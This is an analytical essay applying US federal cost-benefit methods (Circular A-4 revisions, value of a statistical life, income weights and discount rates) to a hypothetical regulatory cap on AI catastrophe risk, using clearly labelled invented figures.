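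| Invented figures, per year | Benefit of Option A | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign deaths left out | $9 billion | $4 billion | $0.9 billion | A |
| $1 million each | $18 billion | $13 billion | $10.8 billion | A |
| $10 million each | $99 billion | $94 billion | $99.9 billion | B |
| $25 million each | $234 billion | $229 billion | $248.4 billion | B |

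B ranks above A if each foreign death is valued at more than about $3.4 million. An agency could therefore include foreigners in its main estimate and still recommend the looser cap, if it used a low enough VSL for them.

### Whether other countries would follow

An agency could also justify Option B while valuing only American lives, if a strict American limit persuaded other governments to adopt their own. Suppose a foreign AI industry poses a further 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million Americans, and its government might copy the American approach and cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. That would save an expected 900 more American lives a year, worth $9 billion. Option B is $3.1 billion worse than A when only American lives count, so B is the better choice if picking it over A raises the chance of the foreign limit by more than about 34 percentage points.

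Nobody could estimate that figure with much confidence, and the critics made the same objection about reciprocity in general. The American Petroleum Institute and its co-signers accepted that a tariff may provoke a predictable response, but called other claims about foreign reactions "extremely speculative". A group of 29 business organisations argued that such chain reactions are rare because each country would prefer to let others bear the cost. Arthur Fraas and colleagues would have given credit only for binding agreements.

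OMB replied that agencies should examine the evidence case by case, including the evidence for free-riding, and should judge foreign policies by the same standards as state policies. That reply is fair on method but offers no evidence. Countries have little history of copying each other's AI safety limits, whereas governments have negotiated over climate for decades, so the business groups' objection would probably carry more weight for an AI limit than for climate rules.

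Some critics of the revision did not want effects on foreigners left out. OMB counted Dudley among those who found the changes to scope "generally reasonable". Viscusi and another peer reviewer, Glenn Blomquist, thought a foreign estimate useful in the situations OMB listed but wanted it to be optional and supplementary. Viscusi and Dudley were also among those who wanted every analysis to include a separate American estimate. OMB refused to require one in all cases, saying that domestic and foreign effects can be hard to separate. In the example, the victims are easy to count by country, so the agency would normally have shown both totals even under the 2023 text.

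### Weights for rich and poor

Standard cost-benefit analysis gives a dollar the same value whoever gains or loses it. Under the 2023 text, agencies could instead weight each group's gains and losses by income. With a reference income m, such as the national median, and a group's income y, the weight is:

Weight = (y ÷ m)^(−1.4)

The exponent is an estimate of how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. OMB took it from a survey of the research and let agencies use another figure where they had reason to. With OMB's exponent, a dollar counts as about $2.64 for someone with half the reference income and about $0.38 for someone with twice that income.

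The result for an AI limit would depend largely on who ends up paying. If developers passed the whole cost on to customers with typical incomes, the weights would change nothing. If the cost fell on shareholders with three times the reference income, each dollar would count as about 21 cents. The extra $4 billion for Option B would then count as about $0.86 billion, just under the $0.9 billion benefit, so B would win, provided that the agency kept the value of a death at $10 million. The agency would have to estimate how the costs divide among customers, employees and investors in a young industry, and a modest change in that guess would reverse the recommendation.

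A long-standing objection to such weights is that taxes and benefit payments can redistribute money at lower cost than regulation, so a wasteful rule is an expensive way to help the poor even if the rich pay for it. Supporters reply that Congress seldom adjusts taxes to offset the effects of a particular rule, so the people who lose from it usually go uncompensated. They add that counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights, which is why OMB called the usual figures "traditionally-weighted" and not unweighted.

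Critics can also object that optional weights let an agency choose its method after seeing the results. As a safeguard, OMB always required agencies to publish the traditional estimate too. The final text added that they should not treat the weighted estimate as primary if it was less informative. In the example, a reader would have seen A ahead in one table and B ahead in the other, and could have asked the agency to defend its choice.

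### The wider argument over the 2023 revision

OMB mostly argued that the guidance had not kept up with twenty years of developments in economics. Many economists agreed, including 102 who wrote in a letter that the update would bring federal practice closer to the best current research. Romer called the draft "exceptionally well researched and documented", and Kenneth Gillingham, another peer reviewer, thought it was a major step forward. OMB chose these quotations itself, and it opened its list with Viscusi's praise, although he disagreed with OMB on scope.

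Supporters also argued that when the guidance is vague or out of date, each agency improvises and its analysts argue with OIRA over points that a clear text would settle. The 2023 text was more than 90 pages long and covered in detail matters that an AI rule would raise. Agencies were to extend the analysis far enough into the future to capture every effect that might change the decision. They were also to prominently display a table of effects without a dollar value, which would suit a rule meant partly to prevent the collapse of institutions.

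In *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility*, Dudley (2023) objected mainly to the government's confidence in its own judgement. She argued that the draft defined the problems that justify federal action so broadly that it put no real constraint on agencies. She also thought it encouraged the federal government to override states and to distrust people's choices as biased. When policies differ from state to state, she argued, the country can learn which ones work, and a single federal rule ends that learning.

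This criticism has some force for ordinary AI regulation, where states have been acting and Congress has not, but it applies less well to a limit on catastrophe risk. If one state permitted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and another demanded 1 in 100,000, a disaster in the lax state would also kill people in the strict one, and nobody would want to find out that way which limit was better. Harm to people outside a transaction is a standard reason to regulate in both the 2003 and 2023 texts. Dudley's warning about overconfidence still applies to the baseline probability, which an agency keen to regulate could easily overstate.

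Other critics accepted the need for an update but thought OMB had changed too much. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist writes that he would have signed a letter from members of the professional society for cost-benefit analysts had he not been an officer at the time. He wanted to promote updates while avoiding "fundamental changes" that would make the guidance less clear and useful. His later comparison of all nine reviews, *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, asks in its subtitle whether OMB had ignored a consensus. Cordes, in *Draft Circular A4 Peer Review Comments*, praised the draft's coverage of the research but found little justification for the particular schedule of declining discount rates that OMB had proposed for effects on later generations.

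Blomquist's position looks stronger after 2025. Much of the value of such guidance comes from its stability, which lets people compare rules across administrations. The 2003 text stayed in force through three changes of president, while the 2023 text lasted fifteen months. A more cautious revision might have lasted longer, although the Trump administration revoked many Biden measures without much regard to their content.

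### What agencies do with the old text

The reinstatement took effect much faster than agencies could update their tools. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, gives an example in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The Environmental Protection Agency's COBRA software estimates the health benefits of cleaner air. Nearly ten months after Trump's order, it still used a 2 percent discount rate by default, and the agency was telling staff to type in the new rates by hand. EDGI opposed the switch.

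EDGI also reports the legal objection that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires peer review of OMB's guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, and that OMB had not arranged any for the change. OMB could answer that the 2003 text was peer reviewed when it was new. It is reasonable to ask whether a twenty-year-old review is enough for a reinstated document, particularly as the research that the nine reviewers commented on in 2023 is still relevant.

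Agencies had to change methods for rules that were already under way. An agency that proposed a rule in the summer of 2024 used the 2023 text, but had to use the 2003 text if it finished the rule in late 2025. The public would have commented on figures that the agency then recalculated with different discount rates, and perhaps without the foreign benefits.

An agency starting on an AI limit today would also be expected to prepare a cost-effectiveness analysis, which gives the cost per life saved without putting a price on the life. Under the 2003 text, major health and safety rules should come with one, an expectation OMB dropped in 2023. The cost per life saved is about $5.6 million for Option A and about $44 million for the step from A to B. Returning to the 2003 text also restores its summary of VSL research, which dates from 2003.

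The circular does leave agencies some freedom to report foreign deaths on a separate line, describe who pays, and depart from average values if they explain why. An agency with a sympathetic White House could use that freedom to defend Option B, but it would have to justify each departure, and OIRA could reject the justification.

The change of text has its largest effect when an agency reconsiders an existing rule. Suppose an agency had adopted Option B under the 2023 text, valuing each foreign death at $10 million, and a later administration wanted to loosen the cap to Option A. Under the 2023 text, loosening would make the world $5.9 billion a year worse off. Under the 2003 text, the agency would count $4 billion in savings to companies against lost American lives valued at $0.9 billion, so it could report a net benefit of $3.1 billion a year without any new evidence about AI. If the agency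 chose to estimate the 900 additional expected deaths abroad each year, it would report them on a separate line.

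## Putting a dollar value on deaths, from one to millions

The $3.1 billion that an agency could claim for loosening the cap depends on valuing each of the 90 extra expected deaths at $10 million. Agencies take such figures from research on what people pay, or give up in wages, to slightly reduce their risk of death. The research doesn't cover what people would pay to escape a large chance of death, which is a problem for a rule about an event that could kill much of the population.

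### Where the figure comes from

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency's public explanation of the method, uses a simple example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group can then expect one fewer death, and its members together would pay $10 million for it:

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

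No one in the group pays $10 million or knows whose death the money prevents. The EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency once proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk" and quoting it per one-in-a-million chance of dying, which would turn $10 million into $10.

The same arithmetic applies to the example rule. With about 340 million Americans, Option A cuts the average person's yearly risk by about 1 in 380,000, which is worth about $26 to that person and costs about $15. Moving from A to B cuts the risk by a further 1 in 3.8 million, which is worth less than $3 per person and costs nearly $12.

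Most of the evidence comes from wages. Suppose that two jobs are alike except that one kills one more worker in every 25,000 each year and pays $400 more. Workers who take the riskier job are accepting $400 ÷ (1/25,000), or $10 million per expected death. Real studies compare many jobs and use statistics to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of education, industry and experience. Survey studies ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. They can cover dangers that no employer pays workers to face, but respondents don't have to spend the money they say they would. The EPA bases its estimate on 26 studies, of which 21 used wages and five used surveys.

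Viscusi (2024), a peer reviewer of the 2023 circular, argues in *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4* that agencies should be much more selective and rely on wage studies that use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of fatal work injuries, which measures job risks more accurately than older data. To his knowledge, only the Transportation Department relies on these studies exclusively. He warns that the older studies may overstate the VSL by 70 to 80 percent, because large, clear-cut estimates are more likely to be published, and he thinks the survey studies suffer badly from the same bias. If he is right, the EPA's figure is especially suspect, since the agency chose its 26 studies in the 1990s.

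The people in these studies are typically workers aged about 40, whereas an AI-designed pathogen would also kill children and pensioners. Viscusi finds that the amount people will pay for safety rises until middle age and then falls, and that it also depends on income. He still supports using one VSL for everyone, for fairness. This values the life of a worker at the 10th percentile of income at 1.9 times the amount implied by that worker's own choices.

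### The official values applied to the example rule

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 cites research that values a statistical life at $1 million to $10 million but does not tell agencies which value to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. Each agency therefore sets its own value.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures that took effect in March 2026, puts the VSL at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a similar figure. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million, all in 2025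 dollars. HHS starts from a research review that put the middle value at $9 million in 2013 and adjusts it for inflation and growth in real earnings. The EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. Inflation alone would bring that to roughly $12 million in 2025 dollars, and income growth would push it higher.

| Invented rule, yearly figures | VSL | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Step from A to B |
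|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example so far | $10 million | $4.0 billion | $0.9 billion | −$3.1 billion |
| EPA, inflation only | about $12 million | $5.8 billion | $2.9 billion | −$2.9 billion |
| Transportation | $14.2 million | $7.8 billion | $5.1 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| HHS, central | $14.1 million | $7.7 billion | $5.0 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| HHS, low | $6.6 million | $0.9 billion | −$2.5 billion | −$3.4 billion |
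| HHS, high | $21.5 million | $14.4 billion | $12.3 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Option A ranks first in every row. Moving from A to B would still be justified only with a VSL above about $44 million, more than twice the highest official figure. HHS assumes the VSL will grow 1.117 percent a year in real terms, and at that rate its central estimate would take about a century to reach that level.

The death toll is a much more likely reason to prefer B. At a VSL of $10 million, B is better if the event would kill more than about 4.4 million Americans instead of 1 million. At the official values of about $14 million, the threshold falls to a little over 3.1 million. An agency that did not know whether an AI-enabled pandemic would kill 2 million people or 5 million could not tell which cap was better, even if it knew the probabilities exactly.

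The circular also asks agencies to consider valuing the years of life a rule saves. HHS values a year at $611,000, which is its VSL divided by 23.1, a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy in years, discounted at 3 percent. If the event mostly killed people with about 10 discounted years left, each death would count for about $6.1 million, and Option A would be only about $0.5 billion better than no rule. Viscusi would reserve this measure for very short extensions of life, and the circular advises against varying the VSL by age.

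### When an agency stops pricing deaths

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the largest health benefits of its air-pollution rules, which come from reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Both pollutants shorten lives. The change came with new emission standards for gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that help form both pollutants. In its economic analysis of the standards, EPA (2026) wrote that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" until it has enough confidence in the modelling. It will still estimate emissions in tons.

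The EPA argued that its earlier analyses had given the public a false sense of precision. It listed uncertainties about how many deaths a given level of pollution causes, especially now that the air is cleaner, and about how to value those deaths. It most strongly criticized a shortcut that assigns the same national average benefit to every ton of pollution cut, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the local chemistry and how many people live nearby. These are real weaknesses, and the EPA had acknowledged many of them before but still published the figures.

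The EPA still reported costs in dollars. The stricter parts of the turbine rule cost $19.4 million in present value at a 3 percent discount rate, while a looser limit for some large, efficient turbines saves their operators between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, so the EPA reported a net saving. The efficient turbines also emit more nitrogen oxides. The EPA noted this drawback in its analysis but did not estimate any illnesses or deaths. In the Federal Register, EPA (2026) estimated that the whole rule would cut emissions in 2032 by between 15 and 296 tons.

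A law-firm commentary on Mondaq (2026) cautions against reading too much into this rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base turbine limits on the best proven technology, taking its cost into account, and a federal appeals court held in 1973 that this does not require a quantified cost-benefit analysis. The turbine limits would have been lawful with or without the missing figures. An analysis written for OIRA serves a different purpose, and leaving out such figures there can change how a rule looks.

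The critics mainly argue that uncertainty calls for a range of figures. In *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, Hirji reports that Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, said the agency had published ranges before and could do so again. In The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026), the law professor Caroline Cecot points out that the agency cited no new science and that costs are uncertain too. She also quotes Dudley, a critic of the 2023 circular, as saying that the answer "is not to stop quantifying the health effects altogether".

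The EPA's press secretary replied that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effects on health (Los Angeles Times, *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*, 2026). Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA when it revised the circular in 2023, told a reporter that a benefit without a dollar figure is easier to ignore when the costs have one (KIOS, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). McCabe, in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, recalls that the EPA estimated the costs of a 2024 power-plant rule at $0.98 billion a year and its health benefits at $6.3 billion, including about 1,200 premature deaths avoided. Under the new practice, only the costs would have a dollar value, so the rule would show a loss of $0.98 billion.

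Economists outside the agency still do the calculation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution. But the agency's table of net benefits does not include outside estimates.

Leaving deaths without a dollar value would weaken the case for an AI limit more than the case for an air rule, because avoided deaths are the AI limit's only benefit in the example. The analysis would count only costs, so it would favor having no limit, and repealing an existing one would appear to be a pure gain. The EPA's reasoning would also apply more strongly to AI. The agency is uncertain about the size of an effect that decades of health research have documented, whereas the 1 in 1,000 baseline for AI would rest on no record of past disasters.

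An agency in that position could still publish expected deaths under several assumed probabilities, and readers could compare the resulting cost per life with any VSL. They could not make that comparison if the agency followed the EPA in reporting only a count, with the number of models tested in place of tons.

### From small risks to large ones

Multiplying a VSL of $10 million by 340 million Americans gives $3.4 quadrillion, roughly a hundred times what the country produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, and the VSL does not imply that anyone would. The agency multiplies the total by a change in probability, and the result can be affordable. Whether the method still works depends on how large that change is for each person.

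In the example, the change is tiny. If the event would instead kill every American, with the same 1 in 1,000 yearly chance, Option A would cut each person's risk by 9 in 10,000, and the VSL implies that each would pay $9,000 a year for it. That is about 14 percent of a median full-time worker's pay before tax, and across the country it adds up to a tenth of national output. The EPA describes its rules as reducing individual risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, so this case is at the edge of the range where analysts use the VSL.

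Beyond that range, what people would pay and what they would accept as compensation drift apart. A simple model shows why. Let w be the money a person can spend over a lifetime and u(w) the wellbeing it provides, with death counted as zero. The most the person would pay to remove a risk of death p is the amount P that satisfies:

u(w − P) = (1 − p) × u(w)

The least the person would accept to take on the same risk is the amount A that satisfies:

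(1 − p) × u(w + A) = u(w)

The table again uses invented figures. The person has $2 million, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, and the scale is set so that the VSL for very small risks is $10 million.

| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,975 | $10,035 |
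| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $0.79 million | $1.49 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.84 million | $295 million |
| Certain death | $10 million | $1.99 million | No sum is enough |

The person can never pay more than $2 million, because that is all they have. The compensation they would demand has no such limit, because money is worth nothing to the dead in this model. As the risk grows, the person needs ever larger sums to make up for the shrinking chance of being alive to spend them. For a large risk, multiplying by the VSL therefore overstates what people would pay to avoid it and understates what they would demand to accept it.

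The right measure depends on who has the prior claim. It is the payment if the public has to buy its safety from AI developers, and the compensation if developers need the public's consent to expose it to danger. Viscusi criticised OMB's 2023 draft for treating the two as interchangeable and wants agencies to use willingness to pay unless they can show that the other measure is valid. He points out that studies find people demanding far more than they would pay, by margins that rational choice cannot explain. That is a good objection for small risks, where the two columns nearly match and a wide gap suggests muddled answers. It is weaker for a 1 in 10 chance of death, because the theory itself predicts that compensation will be almost double the payment.

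The example rule falls in the top rows of the table, so its results would hardly change under either measure. Results would change for a decision about a single AI system that experts thought had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

### Whether a million deaths at once count for more

The VSL comes from deaths that happen separately, at work or on the road. An AI catastrophe would kill people together, which many people feel is worse than the same number of separate deaths. At the official VSL of about $14 million, Option B is the better choice only if each death in the catastrophe counts for more than three times as much as an ordinary one.

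The amounts individuals would pay for their own safety show little sign of such a premium. Someone who cares only about surviving faces the same 1 in 380,000 risk whether or not the neighbours would die on the same day. Any premium has to come from concern for other people or for the country as a whole, and researchers have looked for it mainly with surveys.

*Valuing Risks of Death from Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Viscusi, 2009) reports a survey in which a national sample of Americans chose between policies that would prevent deaths from terrorism, natural disasters and traffic accidents. They valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and nearly twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster. Terrorism and natural disasters can both kill many people at once, so the number killed together does not explain the pattern. Respondents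 may have valued traffic safety partly because they saw car crashes as the greater danger to themselves.

Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes looked at scale more directly in a 1995 study of the London Underground. They found that people would value preventing an Underground death about 50 percent more than preventing a road death. They attributed this premium to passengers' lack of control over the risk, not to the possibility of a large accident. People also have no control over an AI catastrophe, but adding 50 percent to $14.1 million gives about $21 million, still less than half of what B needs.

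Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the research in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017). They compared one accident that kills many people with many accidents that kill one person each, holding total deaths constant, and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. They also explained why such an aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose one policy is certain to kill a known person out of two, while another gives each person a separate 50 percent chance of dying. Expected deaths are the same, and most people would think the second policy fairer, but it brings a 1 in 4 chance that both die. Anyone who prefers it accepts a greater risk of the worst outcome to share the danger equally.

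None of this evidence concerns a million deaths. The surveys mostly describe accidents and attacks of a size that people have read about, and the answers may not be a good guide to valuing an event a thousand times larger. Still, tripling the VSL for an AI rule would go against most of the available research.

Keeping the VSL and adding a separate estimate for the collapse of trade and institutions, which the VSL leaves out, would make a better case. At a VSL of $14.1 million, Option B beats Option A if the event would do more than about $30 trillion in additional harm, roughly a year of US output. Readers can debate whether a pandemic or a war could cost that much, but they have no obvious way to test a multiplier on deaths.

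### If nobody survives

If the event killed every American, the lives of people now alive would be enough to justify Option B, so the agency could choose between the caps without taking a view on future generations. It would need such a view to compare extinction with other disasters, or to decide whether to keep spending on safety once the remaining probability was very small.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than that between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Under the VSL, the third outcome is only about 1 percent worse than the second. The calculation changes if unborn people count. About 3.6 million Americans are born each year,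 so a thousand years at that rate would add 3.6 billion lives. If each counted as much as a life today, extinction would be nearly twelve times as bad as losing 99 percent of the population. Discounting would shrink that ratio a great deal.

Agencies count benefits to people who are not yet born. A rule that keeps a poison out of drinking water for decades gets credit for protecting children who will drink that water in 2050. But those children will exist with or without the rule. Human extinction would prevent future people from existing, and standard regulatory analysis does not count that loss.

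Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the loss from extinction should include people who would never be born. On the total view, each additional good life makes the world better, so preventing extinction is worth far more than the lives of those now alive. Critics object that the same reasoning implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller and much happier one. Others hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that people who are never conceived lose nothing. This view fits cost-benefit analysis more easily, since only existing people can pay for anything, but it has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to create people whose lives were certain to be miserable. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed a compromise in which a new life adds value only if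 its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. The size of the loss from extinction then depends on the threshold, which analysts have no market evidence to set.

An agency could avoid taking sides by asking how much people alive today would pay to ensure that humanity continues. Viscusi similarly argues that if Americans care about people abroad, that concern is itself an American benefit. This approach stays within ordinary cost-benefit methods, but the resulting value may be modest. In a 2019 study of 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that most did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More saw it that way when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences.

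Some economists' totals for AI risk therefore count only people alive now, which avoids the dispute and gives a figure that supporters of the total view would regard as a minimum. An agency could do the same in its main estimate and describe the loss of future generations in words. But the EPA's turbine rule showed that officials can easily pass over a harm described only in words.

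## Discounting a catastrophe that may come soon or late

The example rule's costs fall in the same year as the deaths it prevents, but real safety spending may come long before the harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall them, so testing before release may prevent a disaster decades later. To compare money spent now with harm avoided later, analysts convert both to present values.

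### What a discount rate does

If an effect worth B dollars comes t years from now and the yearly discount rate is r, then:

Present value = B ÷ (1 + r)^t

The table applies the formula to $100 billion of avoided expected harm. It uses the two rates in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, and the 2 percent rate from the 2023 version.

| When the harm would fall | Value today at 7 percent | At 3 percent | At 2 percent |
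|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $71 billion | $86 billion | $91 billion |
| In 30 years | $13 billion | $41 billion | $55 billion |
| In 100 years | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | $14 billion |

Agencies discount the value of prevented deaths as well as money. Many people think this is wrong, since a death in 2056 is as bad for the victim as a death today. Two arguments for the practice do not suit an AI catastrophe very well. The usual defence is that society could invest the money now and use the proceeds to protect more people later, but a large enough disaster would destroy the investments too. Economists add that if analysts discounted costs but not lives, postponing a life-saving programme would always seem to make it cheaper per life, but a postponed limit protects nobody in the meantime.

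Rising incomes offset part of the discount because they raise the value of a statistical life (VSL). At a 3 percent discount rate, with the VSL growth that HHS assumes, the present value of preventing a death falls by less than 2 percent for each year of delay.

### The two rates of 2003

The 3 percent rate is meant to reflect how people trade consumption now for consumption later. Anyone who buys a Treasury bond gives up some spending today for more in the future, at almost no risk. OMB therefore took the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, subtracted inflation and averaged the result over thirty years. The average was 3.1 percent, which OMB rounded to 3.

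The 7 percent rate is the average return on private capital before tax. If a rule makes companies cancel investments, the country loses what those investments would have earned. Agencies seldom know how much of a rule's cost comes out of investment rather than consumption, so OMB told them to report results at both rates.

Option A can pass a cost-benefit test at one of the two rates and fail it at the other. Suppose that each year's $5 billion of spending under Option A prevented the same $9 billion of harm, but some years later. With a constant VSL, Option A would break even at a delay of about 9 years at 7 percent, 20 years at 3 percent and 30 years at 2 percent.

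For rules with important effects on future generations, the 2003 text lets agencies add a calculation at a lower, positive discount rate. OMB reasoned that people not yet born have no say in the decision and that nobody knows what the right rate will be so far ahead. At 1 percent, $100 billion of harm a century away is worth $37 billion today. But the agency must still report results at 3 and 7 percent, and an official reading the summary would see $5 billion and $0.1 billion first.

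### How OMB reached 2 percent

In 2023, OMB repeated its earlier calculation with data for 1993 to 2022. One of its two changes was to use yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds for the years from 2003, because these show the real return investors expected when they bought. The old method subtracts actual inflation, which investors could not have known in advance. The new data gave a rate of 1.7 percent, while the old method would have given 1.4 percent.

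OMB made the other change after several public commenters on the draft argued that the consumer price index overstates inflation, partly because it doesn't fully account for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. OMB agreed and adopted the personal consumption expenditures index, which rises about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly. Subtracting less inflation raised the real yield from 1.7 to 2.0 percent.

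OMB's discount rate depends a good deal on its choice of a thirty-year period. Before the inflation correction, its method gives 2.0 percent over 35 years and 2.6 percent over 40. But a study of relatively safe assets around the world found an average real rate of only about 0.8 percent between 1900 and 2016. OMB chose thirty years because it thought the period was long enough to smooth out booms and slumps and short enough to reflect a lasting change in rates.

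Several critics, including the peer reviewers Romer and Viscusi, thought that the Federal Reserve's efforts to revive the economy had held yields artificially low for much of the period. OMB replied that real rates had started falling two decades before the Great Recession, and that the Fed could not cut its rate much below zero in the slumps, which would have kept real rates too high. Either way, the case against 3 percent is strong, because one common measure of the real yield had stayed below 3 percent in every quarter since 2003, according to OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis*.

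The passages Blomquist quotes from the nine peer reviews support a weaker conclusion than the near-consensus for about 3 percent that he sees in them. Gillingham and Viscusi both suggested 2 percent as the main rate, and William Pizer, an economist at Resources for the Future, reached 3 percent by adding one percentage point for risk to a risk-free rate of 2 percent. The reviewers agreed more clearly that 1.7 percent was falsely precise and that agencies should show results at several rates. OMB declined to require several rates because agencies would have to publish their undiscounted yearly figures, and any reader could then apply another rate.

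The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, objected to deriving the discount rate from bond yields at all. It argued that the rate expresses how much the future ought to count, which is an ethical choice, and that using bond yields makes the choice look scientific. Some economists who wanted a lower rate also regarded it as an ethical question. OMB replied that bond yields are a real price at which people and society can trade present for future consumption, which gives analysts an objective starting point.

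That reply is good for about the next thirty years, the period in which people buy and sell such bonds. It is much weaker for harm in 2150, because the people who would suffer it cannot take part in today's markets.

### Why the rate falls for the distant future

OMB's 2023 guidance set the discount rate at 2.0 percent through 2079 and 1.9 percent for 2080 to 2094. The rate then fell by a tenth of a point roughly every decade, reaching 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172.

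Uncertainty about future interest rates justifies a lower discount rate for more distant harms, even without any ethical concern for later generations. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. At 1 percent, $100 billion of harm a century away is worth $37 billion today, and at 3 percent it is worth $5 billion. The average is $21 billion, which is equivalent to a certain rate of about 1.6 percent, below the 2 percent midpoint. Over 300 years, the equivalent rate falls to about 1.2 percent, because the high-rate case makes up a smaller share of the average the further ahead the harm lies. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998.

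To turn the idea into a schedule of discount rates, OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates. Each path stayed at the starting rate for thirty years and then varied, partly at random, without falling below zero. OMB averaged the present values and calculated the yearly rates that would produce those averages. It acknowledged that the ban on negative rates strongly influenced the result. A looser limit would have made the discount rate fall faster.

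The schedule makes only a modest difference over a century. Discounted to 2026, $100 billion of harm in 2126 is worth about $15 billion under the schedule and $14 billion at a flat 2 percent. The same harm in 2172 is worth about $8.5 billion under the schedule, $5.6 billion at a flat 2 percent and $1.3 billion at a flat 3 percent.

Some critics worried that a declining rate would lead agencies to reverse themselves. A rule that passes today because its distant benefits are discounted at a low rate might fail in fifty years, when the same benefits are close enough to be discounted at a higher one. Kenneth Arrow and other economists had argued in 2014 that a reversal is reasonable if it reflects new information about interest rates, provided that governments keep the schedule up to date. OMB accordingly planned to update its rates every three years, starting in 2026, but the rescission came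 before the first update.

### What replaced the 7 percent rate

The 2023 text accounted for lost investment with the shadow price of capital, a factor that converts a dollar of investment into the consumption it would eventually produce. OMB told agencies to try two values if a rule was likely to affect investment substantially. A factor of 1.0 assumes that foreign investors replace all the investment the rule displaces, and a factor of 1.2 assumes that they replace none of it. With the higher factor, agencies were to test two extremes, one where all the costs and none of the benefits fall on investment, and one where the reverse is true.

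In the example, applying a factor of 1.2 to costs alone would raise Option A's cost from $5 billion to $6 billion a year and Option B's from $9 billion to $10.8 billion. Option A would still have a net benefit of $3 billion, but Option B would lose $0.9 billion and look worse than having no rule. OMB thought the true factor was probably closer to 1.0.

Multiplying costs by a shadow price of 1.2 reduces the value of benefits relative to costs by a sixth, however far off the benefits are, whereas a 7 percent discount rate reduces the value of avoiding harm a century away to almost nothing. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which wanted analysts to pay more attention to lost investment, called the 7 percent rate a crude rule of thumb.

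Its own proposal would have changed the results much more than OMB's. It assumed that capital earns 7 percent and that investors reinvest 80 percent of the return, so displaced investment would have grown by 5.6 percent a year. If analysts discount this growth at only 1.7 percent, the investment's value has no limit, and even a dollar of displaced investment outweighs any finite benefit to consumers. An AI cap that displaced any investment could then never pass a cost-benefit test. OMB rejected the 80 percent figure, citing evidence from the 2006–09 housing collapse that people save only 20 to 40 percent of changes in their housing wealth. An infinite value for investment is also hard to take seriously as a guide to policy, since it would justify almost any sacrifice today to build more factories.

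Private returns also include a reward for risk, and several commenters wanted the discount rate to include one too. OMB preferred to adjust the benefits themselves for risk. It noted that some rules, like insurance, bring their largest benefits in bad times and should be discounted at less than the risk-free rate. A limit on catastrophe risk seems to fit this description. But the danger may be greatest in futures where AI has made the country rich. The benefits would then rise and fall with prosperity, which would support a higher rate. An agency would struggle to show which effect was stronger.

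### When the return to 3 and 7 percent matters

If AI catastrophe is mainly a risk of the next few years, the 2025 change in discount rates hardly affects the case for a limit. Harm five years away loses about 5 percent of its present value when the rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, and about a fifth when it rises to 7 percent. An error in the baseline probability could easily change the estimate far more.

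Uncertainty about the date does not greatly change this result. If $100 billion of harm is equally likely to occur in 5 years or in 100, its average present value is $46 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and $52 billion at 2 percent. At 3 percent, the early date accounts for about 94 percent of the total, so evidence about the chance of an early disaster is more useful to the agency than a better discount rate.

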